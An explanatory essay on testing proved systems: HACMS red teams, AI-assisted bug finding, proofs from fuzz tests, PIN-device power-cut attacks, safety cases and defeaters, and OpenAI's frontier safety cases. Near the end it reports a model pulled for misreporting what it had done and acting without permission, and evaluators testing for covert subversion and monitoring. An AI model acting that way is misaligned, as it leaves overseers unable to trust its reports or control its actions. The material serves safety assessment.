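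Phase 2 came closer to testing a theorem. The onboard computer that communicates with the ground now ran the seL4 kernel, which divided it into one partition for the critical code and another for Linux and the camera software. The attackers received full control of the Linux partition. If the assumptions behind seL4's proofs hold, such an attacker can't reach the other partition. One of those assumptions is that no device writes to memory by itself. The camera software had access to low-level drivers for the camera and Wi-Fi hardware, so the attackers were well placed to look for a device that violated this assumption. After six weeks, they had not escaped from the partition. In one test they attacked from inside the quadcopter during flight, and it kept flying without its camera software.

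The two Phase 3 attacks in the table were planned demonstrations, so they are weaker evidence than six weeks in which attackers could try whatever they liked. DARPA (2025) reports that two test pilots were on board during the last attack.

The proofs did not cover some attacks. Cofer and colleagues assumed that an authorised user may give any order, including one that crashes the aircraft, and that nobody can stop an enemy from jamming the radio. An attacker who steals an authorised user's identity therefore defeats the system without contradicting any proof. The helicopter's flight computer also kept a commercial operating system without such proofs, because the computer running seL4 isolated the flight computer from the outside world. Most of the tool that assembled the final software had no proof either. A further exercise could sensibly start with the commercial operating system and the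 assembly tool.

### How the result grew in the retelling

In its final report, quoted by Cofer and colleagues, the red team carefully described the vehicles as "resilient against most forms of attack" and said it had found no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or isolation failures in the verified components it assessed in the last phase. DARPA now states that the system has never been hacked. That may well be true, but few people have had the chance to try hacking it.

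In August 2021, DARPA invited visitors at the hacker conference DEF CON to take over one of its quadcopters. A programme manager said nobody succeeded, according to Potomac Officers Club, and Air & Space Forces Magazine described the software as "unhackable". The conference brought in people with no connection to the project, but a visitor may spend only an afternoon on a problem that needs months. Fonseca and colleagues took more than eight months to find their 16 bugs, and the attack on the Needham-Schroeder protocol went unnoticed for 17 years.

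The original attackers were less independent than the phrase "red team" suggests. Fisher, in *DARPA's HACMS Program*, notes that they took part in design meetings, and Cofer and colleagues call them "friendly adversaries" whose findings went into the next version. This arrangement helps improve a system because the attackers understand it well and the developers hear about problems early. It is less suitable for a final assessment, because attackers who sit through the design discussions may come to share the designers' beliefs about what can't happen. A developer could use a friendly team during development, then hire a second team that has met nobody on the project for the last round.

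### How much it helps to know the rule

An experiment by Anthropic gives some idea of what attackers gain from a list of assumptions. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, the researchers collected 21 logic bugs disclosed between 2016 and 2026. Logic bugs make a program break a rule it should follow, often without crashing. Nine of the 21 were in the database SQLite, eight in an image library, and four in two compression libraries.

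The AI model Claude Mythos 5 received the source code from before the repair. In the "blind" trials it got nothing else and had to work out for itself which rules the code should obey. In the "informed" trials the researchers also told it the rule that the bug violates. The model had three runs per bug, with up to 1,000 inputs in each. It scored a success if any input made the faulty program give a different result from the repaired one. The researchers compared four methods:

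| Method | Found without the rule | Found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Code review: the model reads the code, suspects a fault and tests it | 11 | 20 |
| Informal proof: the model argues step by step that the code is correct | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution: a tool works out which inputs lead to a given outcome | 0 | 13, of which the tool itself confirmed 2 |
| Fuzzing with the model's help | 0 | 1 |

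The model found almost every bug by reading and reasoning when it was given the rule the program was supposed to follow, but missed about half or more without it. Most of the difficulty was therefore in guessing what the program was supposed to do, and the researchers call "forming the hypothesis given only the source code" a continuing challenge. A tester of a proved system has an advantage because the theorem and its assumptions already state many of the rules.

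A real list of assumptions would probably help less than the hints in this experiment, because the researchers knew which rule each bug broke and gave the model only that rule. A tester with 40 assumptions doesn't know which are false. Trying each one three times takes 120 runs, which is practical for an AI system, but no number of runs helps if the list omits the assumption that matters. People had also already found all 21 bugs, so we may learn little from the experiment about bugs too subtle for anyone to have noticed.

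The models may also have read about some of the bugs during training, so the researchers asked nine models about each bug without showing them the code. Claude Opus 5 and later models each recalled at least eight of the ten bugs disclosed up to 2024, but at most one of the 11 disclosed afterwards. Nine of the 21 bugs were recognised by none of the models. In a blind review, a newer model, Mythos 5.2, found five of those nine and ten of the other 12. If recognition made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would still occur about 18% of the time, so the sample is too small to show how much memory helped.

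Memorization could distort the comparison between the two columns in either direction. If the model recalled some bugs without the rule, the blind scores are too high and the rule helps more than the table indicates. But the rule may also have prompted the model to recall a bug report from its training data, in which case the informed scores are too high. Repeating the experiment with bugs disclosed after the model's training would settle this.

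Writing a rule in a form that a machine can check may be even more useful. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes Code-Augur, a tool that infers rules from a program and inserts them into the code as assertions, which are checks that fail as soon as a rule is broken. For example, a rule might require two parts of a program to use the same number of audio channels. A fuzzer then searches for inputs that bring the program closer to breaking the rule, instead of waiting for a crash. On two benchmarks, this method found 34% to 370% more bugs than other systems based on AI agents. An inferred rule can be wrong, so when an assertion fails, somebody has to decide whether the fault is in the program or the rule.

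### Bugs that fuzzing had missed

Fuzz tests can also supply the specifications for a proof. In October 2026, Anthropic described a project with Theorem, a company that specialises in program verification. RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ* ("Hidden errors in software") reports that Claude turned the existing fuzz tests of open-source libraries into specifications, then produced proofs that, under certain conditions, the code won't crash. The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where other programs call a library, in 123 libraries. The proof checker Rocq, formerly called Coq, checked them all.

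The work exposed hundreds of bugs, some of which had survived years of testing. They included:

- a counter in a decompression program that could fall below zero and cause a write outside the permitted memory;
- a fault in an image decoder that appears only with almost 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory;
- a read outside the permitted memory that depends on the order of operations on open files;
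- a vulnerability in libexpat, a popular library for reading XML files.

The image decoder shows why a proof attempt can find a bug that fuzzing misses. Fuzzers usually try small files because they can run more of them per second, so they are unlikely to produce a 64 MB file with the right contents. A proof has to cover every file size the specification allows, so it can't be completed while any of them causes a crash. Claude repaired faults it found and then proved the new version.

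Anthropic acknowledges that these proofs have the usual limits. They establish particular properties for particular inputs under particular assumptions, and only for programs that do one thing at a time. They apply to RISC-V machine code running in a simulated version of Linux, but most people run these libraries on other processors, for which a compiler produces different code. A specification made from a fuzz test also covers only the calls that the test makes, like the theorem about a single read from a buffer. If the test checks only for crashes, the proof doesn't establish that the answers are right. The proofs total about 180 million lines, too many for anyone to read, so reviewers should spend their time on the specifications.

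Formal proof work at Category Labs, which develops blockchain software, similarly exposed bugs in the company's code that reviews by Claude Opus 4.8 had missed. One of its theorems states that any transaction the network accepts can pay at least its fee when it runs. Proving this about a model of the system took four person-weeks in July 2025, although the company thinks AI agents could now do most of that work. Blind code review did best in Anthropic's experiment, but a team that relied on it alone would have missed the bugs at Category Labs.

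### What 300 trials without a failure support

Suppose that testers run a program on 300 independently chosen random inputs and it never fails. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If the failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials would be about 4.9%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. This is the 3/N rule from the warehouse robot example, with N = 300.

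The limit applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. For example, a program might crash whenever a file's header gives the size as 65,535, one of 65,536 possible values. If the testers choose sizes at random, the true failure rate is about 0.0015%, and 300 trials have less than a 0.5% chance of revealing it. Their conclusion that the rate is below 1% is correct for random sizes, but an attacker who has read the code will choose 65,535 and crash the program every time. Fisher and colleagues likewise contrast random, independent failures with an adversary who "can drive a system into its failure modes".

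The trials also have to be independent. Three hundred small variations on one file may all take the same path through the program, so they can amount to little more than one trial. The limit applies only to the version the testers ran.

Counting each red team as a single trial can give a limit that includes adversaries. If ten teams of similar skill attack independently with the same access and budget, and all fail, the chance that another such team would succeed is below 26% with 95% confidence. For a limit of 1%, about 300 teams would have to fail. One team's failure gives a limit of 95%, which is practically useless. HACMS relied mainly on one team, so the case for its vehicles has to rest on the proofs and on what that team tried, rather than on statistics.

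### How likely were the attackers to succeed?

A failed attack is stronger evidence if the attackers would probably have found a fault that was there. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that some program breaks a certain rule. A review like the blind one in Anthropic's experiment finds nothing. That review missed 10 of 21 known bugs, so the chance that the program breaks the rule is now

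(0.5 × 10/21) / (0.5 × 10/21 + 0.5) ≈ 32%

If the reviewer had been told the rule, the miss rate would be 1 in 21 and the result would be about 5%. Finding no fault is therefore much stronger evidence that there is none when the attacker knew what to look for. Both figures assume that a fault in this program would be as easy to find as the ones in the benchmark, which is probably too optimistic for a program that experts have already examined.

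A team can estimate its chance of success by attacking a copy of the system in which someone has planted faults. Each fault should violate a different assumption on the list. Examples include a missing size check, a repeated packet number and a device that writes to memory. If the team finds seven out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate on faults of that kind is about 35% to 93%. That is a rough estimate, but it is better evidence than the team's reputation. The first HACMS round similarly showed that the team could break ordinary vehicle software, though not that it could find a subtle hole in seL4's assumptions.

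### Common mistakes

Many red-team exercises test only situations that the proof's model already covers. This happens when the team tests in a simulator built from the same model, or when the rules forbid everything that the proof assumes won't happen. To detect this, the team can list beside each assumption the attempted attacks that would have succeeded if the assumption were false. An assumption with no attacks listed beside it has not been tested.

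Weak attackers are hard to notice because their failures look the same as those of strong ones. In the privacy audits of shuffled training data, the weakest attacker found no violation where two stronger ones did. The organisers should therefore give at least one attacker more power than they expect a real one to have. If that attacker fails, the result also applies to weaker ones. If the attack succeeds, the organisers can remove the attacker's advantages one at a time to learn which were needed.

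A team may also stop at its first finding, which is usually the easiest fault to find but not necessarily the most serious or the only one. While looking for 21 known bugs, Anthropic's models came across 316 others in the same old software versions, according to Help Net Security, although a language model rather than a person confirmed them. Maintainers already knew about or had fixed 189 of them. Once an attack succeeds, the team should block that route, even with a crude temporary repair, and keep testing until the budget runs out.

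The opposite mistake is to accept every reported finding. In an earlier Anthropic project, an AI agent inferred the properties that code should have and tested whether the code had them. Anthropic sent the most important candidate bugs to three human experts and dropped any that even one expert doubted. The reviews took an average of an hour per bug. Dropping doubtful bugs keeps false alarms away from maintainers, but a red team testing a safety claim should investigate them, because one may be real.

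People also have to judge how serious each finding is. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* describes 27 findings. The model gave the wrong severity rating to 14 of them, 13 too high and one too low. Severity depends on who can reach the faulty code and what privileges they need, which is hard to tell from the source code. A crash in an archive parser may be a nuisance on a laptop but an emergency on a hospital's only server, so somebody who knows where the system runs should set the final rating.

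## Repairing the model and the safety claim

After a red team breaks a proved system, the quickest response is to patch the code. But unless someone also corrects the environment model or the specification, the proof still assumes the attack can't happen, and it won't reveal the next attack of the same kind.

### From a finding to a new proof

A fuller repair has six steps:

1. Reproduce the attack on the version that failed, and keep the evidence.
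2. Decide which gap it shows.
3. Extend the model until the attack appears in it as a counterexample.
4. Change the system.
5. Prove the claim again in the extended model.
6. Search for related attacks.

An attack is harder to reproduce when it works only some of the time. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two vulnerabilities that US government testers found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The testers first thought that attackers couldn't exploit the vulnerabilities, but then combined them with another kind of attack and succeeded about half the time. A team that retries such an attack once after a repair learns little from a failure, because the attack would fail half the time even if the repair did nothing. Five failures in a row would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. If an attack works only 10% of the time, the team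 needs 29 failures in a row to bring that chance below 5%.

To decide which gap a finding shows, the team can check whether the model allows the run that caused the failure. If it doesn't, there is a model gap. If it does, and the run breaks the specification, the proof should have ruled it out, so the proof or its checker is faulty, or the code had no proof. If the model allows the run and the specification permits it, but people still object to the result, the specification is wrong. Krentsel and colleagues match each diagnosis with a repair:

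| Diagnosis | What to revise | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement gap | The specification, and the checks that enforce it | A key-value store that doesn't store values |
| Model gap | The model, the checks, and any monitors or safeguards; the system too if necessary | A PIN device that loses power |
| Evaluation gap | The system, with a new test for the fault | A timing bug that no test reached |

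In the third step, the team should confirm that the old system fails in the new model before it tries any repair, as researchers did when they re-analysed Wi-Fi. This step is easy to skip because the team already knows that the attack works.

For the PIN device, the team also has to confirm that the correct PIN still opens it after the repair, because a device that rejects every PIN would also pass the new proof.

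### The PIN device, repaired three times

The team first adds a power cut to the model as a step that sets the counter c to 0 but leaves w, the actual number of wrong guesses in a row, unchanged. A model checker then immediately finds the attack: three wrong guesses, a power cut and a fourth wrong guess.

The obvious repair is to store the counter in permanent memory. A power cut then changes neither number, so the old invariant (w equals c, and c is at most 3) holds after every step and the proof succeeds again.

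However, this model treats a guess as a single step. Suppose the real program compares the PIN, shows the result and then writes the new count. A thief who cuts the power after the device rejects a PIN, but before it writes the count, raises w by 1 and leaves c unchanged. He can try all 10,000 PINs this way, one per power cut, which is how the IP Box attacked the iPhone. The second proof is as valid as the first, but it applies only to a device that compares and writes in a single step.

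The team therefore splits a guess into its parts, allows a power cut between any two, and has the device write first:

1. If c is below 3, write c + 1 to permanent memory.
2. Compare the PIN.
3. If it is correct, write 0.

After the first step, c is greater than w, so the two are no longer always equal. The new invariant is that w ≤ c ≤ 3 at all times, and that w ≤ c − 1 between the first write and the comparison. The first write adds 1 to c before the comparison, so w is still at most c after a wrong PIN adds 1 to it. A power cut between the write and the comparison can leave c too high, but never too low. A correct PIN sets w to 0, and c can't be lower than that. Since c never exceeds 3, w never reaches 4.

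This repair can permanently lock the owner out. If the battery fails at the wrong moment three times in a row, the device locks even though nobody has entered a wrong PIN. The specification allows this because it limits wrong guesses but doesn't rule out locking too early, so somebody has to decide whether that is acceptable.

The proof now also assumes that the memory either completes each write or leaves the old value in place. Suppose the memory holds c as two bits and changes the right-hand bit first. To go from 1 to 2, it has to change 01 to 10, and a power cut halfway leaves 00. A thief can make one wrong guess, start another, and cut the power halfway through the write. This resets the count to 0, and he can repeat it for as long as he likes.

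The device can avoid this by using three bits and setting one per attempt: 000, 001, 011, 111. Each write changes a single bit, so there is no wrong number in between. This third repair still assumes that nobody can rewrite the memory from outside.

| Design | What defeats it | Wrong guesses gained each time |
|---|---|---|
| Counter in erasable memory | Cutting the power after the third wrong guess | 3 |
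| Permanent memory, compare first | Cutting the power between comparing and writing | 1 |
| Permanent memory, write first, two bits | Cutting the power during the write | 1 |
| Permanent memory, write first, one bit per attempt | Copying the memory chip and restoring the copy | 3 |

### Whether repair ever ends

Every design in the table gives some thief unlimited guesses, which fits Krentsel and colleagues' argument that adding detail to a model only moves its boundary. Similarly, each new version of the debate researchers' protocol needed a different assumption about the debaters.

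However, the repair can be complete for one kind of attack. Once the model allows a power cut between any two steps, the proof covers every attack that relies on such a cut, including those nobody has thought of. The sixth step is meant to achieve this. If the team had asked at the start where else a power cut could do harm, it would have found the second attack before building the second device.

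Repairing the system as a whole has no end point, so progress has to be measured in other ways. One measure is the cost of the cheapest known attack. A £200 box that works on 100 stolen phones costs £2 per phone. If copying a chip takes £300 of skilled work each time, a thief who can sell an unlocked phone for £150 will give up, but someone who wants a diplomat's messages won't. Another measure is whether the remaining assumptions are easier to test. An engineer can cut the power to a memory chip during 10,000 writes and read the result each time, but no test can show that the model leaves out nothing important.

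Krentsel and colleagues suggest that researchers measure how often the remaining gaps cause failures, how much harm they do, and what it costs to find them. They expect the cost of finding the next important gap to rise as AI agents get better at closing the common ones. A rising cost is encouraging only if the search stays equally good, because the cost also rises when a team runs out of ideas.

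### When to monitor, narrow or withdraw

Each repair to the PIN device either used engineering to make a false assumption true or removed the need for the assumption. Such a repair is usually best when an adversary can break the assumption at will. If it is too expensive or impossible, there are three alternatives.

Monitoring suits an assumption that can fail without an attacker and leaves time to react. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a program on a graphics processor that works until a driver update reduces its available memory. A monitor that checks the memory can raise an alarm before the program fails. They recommend deciding the response to each alarm in advance and adding independent measurements, because a monitor built from the same model may have the same omissions. Monitoring suits the PIN device less well. A sensor could detect falling voltage, but the device would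 have to save the count before the power ran out, and a thief can practise his timing on his own device.

Narrowing the claim works if the narrower claim is still useful. "At most three wrong guesses in a row, unless somebody rewrites the memory chip" is a reasonable promise to most phone owners. The same promise with the exception "unless somebody cuts the power" is useless, because any thief can do that. The condition also has to appear wherever the claim does, or people will remember only the claim.

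If no useful claim is left, or nobody yet knows how to repair the system, the developer should withdraw the claim and stop relying on it. This can be temporary. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it used smaller ones to assess the model's behaviour and test its safeguards. The next month it cancelled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi quotes a report that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more inclined to act without permission. OpenAI hoped to train later models from the same base. Neither case involved a formal proof, but in both OpenAI delayed or cancelled its plans because the evidence for safety was too weak.

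### The assurance-revision loop

Krentsel and colleagues describe software development as two loops. In the inner loop, developers or AI agents revise the program while the specification, the model and the evaluator stay fixed. In the outer loop, which they call the assurance-revision loop, people use evidence from testing and deployment to revise those three as well. Its steps resemble the six above, but it also includes a gradual release, with conditions for stopping and a tested way to restore the old version. The team would require the key-value store to keep whatever clients supply, test it with unpredictable values, and perhaps add a monitor that compares returned values with the originals. The team would then release the new version to a few users before the rest.

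They argue that this loop has two bottlenecks. Human judgment limits how fast anyone can narrow the requirement gap, because only people with the authority to decide what is acceptable can settle an ambiguity. For example, an AI agent that has handled thousands of refunds below $100 should ask before it pays its first one above $1,000, and somebody has to be available to answer. Faithful evaluation limits how fast anyone can narrow the model gap, because realistic tests are slow and expensive. More attention from the people in charge is harder to buy than more computing power or better AI models. Adding AI reviewers doesn't remove either bottleneck if they all work from the same incomplete specification and model.

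The investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face supports the point about human attention. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), three outside researchers had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

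Cheap tests can reduce the need for expensive ones. If an AI agent produces 1,000 versions of a program, testing them all realistically at £50 each would cost £50,000. If a 10p simulation first rejects 95% of them, the total falls to £2,600, with £100 spent on simulations and £2,500 on realistic tests. This helps only if the versions the simulation rejects would also have failed the realistic test.

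The argument about bottlenecks is plausible, but Krentsel and colleagues offer it as part of a research agenda and haven't measured where the time is spent. The PIN device is a partial exception, because the missing step was thinking of cutting the power. A faithful test needed only a real phone and a £200 box, and nobody would have disputed that uncounted PIN guesses were unacceptable.

### Safety cases and defeaters

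The outer loop needs a record of what the team claims, why, and what would make it change its mind. Engineers in several industries keep one in the form of a safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, arrange it as a tree, with the main claim at the top, smaller claims below it and evidence at the bottom. For the PIN device, the main claim is that nobody can make four wrong guesses in a row. It follows from three smaller claims:

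- The program meets the specification in the model. The evidence is the proof.
- The real device does nothing relevant that the model leaves out. The evidence is a series of tests with power cuts, heat and interrupted writes.
- The device runs the proved program. The evidence is a record of how the developers built and installed it.

Bloomfield and Rushby want each step to be deductive, meaning that the smaller claims guarantee the larger one. The step from the tests to the second claim isn't deductive, because something the team didn't test could also change the count. To make it deductive, the team has to add a "side claim" that its list of dangers is complete. If nobody can support the side claim yet, it stays in the tree to show that something is missing.

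A defeater is a reason a step in the argument might be wrong. An undercutting defeater weakens the evidence without contradicting the claim, for example if the team ran its power-cut tests on a simulator. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a video of somebody entering a fourth wrong PIN. The team has to answer each defeater by showing that it is mistaken or changing the system or the argument.

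Good evidence must be more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a measure of this. If e is the evidence and c is now the claim, its weight is

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

Suppose e is a red team's failure to find a fault. P(e | c) is 1, because the team finds nothing when there is no fault. P(e | not c) is the chance that the team misses a fault that exists. In Anthropic's experiment, blind code review missed 10 of 21 bugs, which gives a weight of about 0.35. Reviewers who knew the rule missed 1 of 21, which gives about 0.91. A power-cut attack cannot show up in a simulator with no power switch, so both probabilities are 1 and the weight is 0. Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer ratings such as "low" and "high" to numbers, but the comparison is useful even when the figures are rough.

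They are also cautious about calculating confidence in a whole safety case. If a case depends on 20 independent claims and the team is 95% sure of each, the chance that all are true is about 36% (0.95²⁰). They cite a review of 12 more elaborate methods, all of which could give implausible results.

They consider a case finished when the team has dealt with every doubt it found and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Small doubts may remain if the team has examined and consciously accepted them. No team can fully establish that it has found every doubt, so in practice this standard requires a thorough search and a record of it.

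People who build a case for a system tend to notice the evidence in its favour. As a remedy, Bloomfield and Rushby propose a countercase, in which a different team argues that the main claim is false. That team needs only one strong defeater to succeed, just as an attacker needs only one exploit. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) sorts defeaters from published cases into types, which could give such a team a starting list.

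### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. In *The Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave (2009) investigated why the safety case had not prevented the accident.

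Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish", as quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. It contained many errors and missed the main dangers. The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so writing the safety case became a paperwork exercise. According to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, it took four years to produce, and earlier incidents should have served as a warning. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* adds that the consultants' fees exceeded £3 million and that the work diverted resources from managing safety.

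Thirty years of flying is weaker evidence than it seems. If a fault destroyed an aircraft once a century on average, the fleet would have about a 74% chance of avoiding such a loss for 30 years. The measure above gives that record a weight of only about 0.15. Engineers had also modified the Nimrod, including for in-flight refuelling, so some of its record came from what was effectively a different aircraft.

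Haddon-Cave thought that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss. One of his 84 recommendations was to rename safety cases "risk cases", presumably so that their authors would look for risks instead of arguing for safety. The government accepted 80 of the recommendations but rejected the new name, according to slides from the UK's Military Aviation Authority (MAA, 2014).

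Requiring a list of defeaters would not alone have fixed this. People who believe an aircraft is safe can fill in a list of doubts as mechanically as any other form, and the Nimrod already had an independent adviser. A reviewer can look for signs that the team genuinely searched for defeaters, such as one that led to a design change or delayed a decision. If every defeater in a large safety case turned out to be mistaken, the team may not have searched thoroughly.

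### Adversarial review of frontier AI

Safety cases for the most capable AI systems are much newer. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) still called the debate "nascent".

The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* assigned an internal advisory group to recommend safeguards. The company's leaders could accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversaw their decisions. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September 2026, goes further. It proposes that developers be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces whatever scores well. OpenAI calls full safety cases an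 "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

Several parts of the proposal call for adversarial review. One heading Zvi lists is "Dissents (pre-mortems)". In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a project has failed and explain how, which makes it easier to raise doubts. Several senior managers review the safety case, and each can veto the run. They include the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* ("OpenAI proposes safety guidelines for frontier AI training"). The managers responsible for a run also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should repeatedly red-team the training environment. The guidelines cover only this stage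 of training, not the model's later use.

The vetoes are better than advice that leaders can reject, but everyone who holds one works for the company and may want the run to go ahead. Zvi would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff. He worries that the proposal relies on lists of risks, and doubts that following the whole proposal would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. His worry about lists resembles the problem with the side claim for the PIN device, which nobody could fully support.

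By November, OpenAI was using safety cases and requiring a safety review before a model moved to its next stage, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It also signed agreements with four outside organisations. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the claims they will test, in which "subversion" means working covertly against the developers' intentions:

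- Training did not encourage subversion.
- Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not produce it.
- Models have not attempted it during use inside the company.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

One confirmed example of subversion would refute the third claim, while the second depends on how strong the red team is. Transluce, another of the four firms, will look for what is missing from OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In the terms of *Assurance 2.0*, this is a search for undercutting defeaters.

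Critics doubt these reviews are independent enough. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects that the company can withhold information from Apollo and choose which employees Apollo may interview. OpenAI has acknowledged that another assessor, METR, will do less than METR itself proposed for such assessments. Zvi welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks they have less access than OpenAI's chief executive promised.

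The rules on publication partly address this criticism. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Anyone who relies on the safety case should record each such refusal as an open defeater for the claim it affects.
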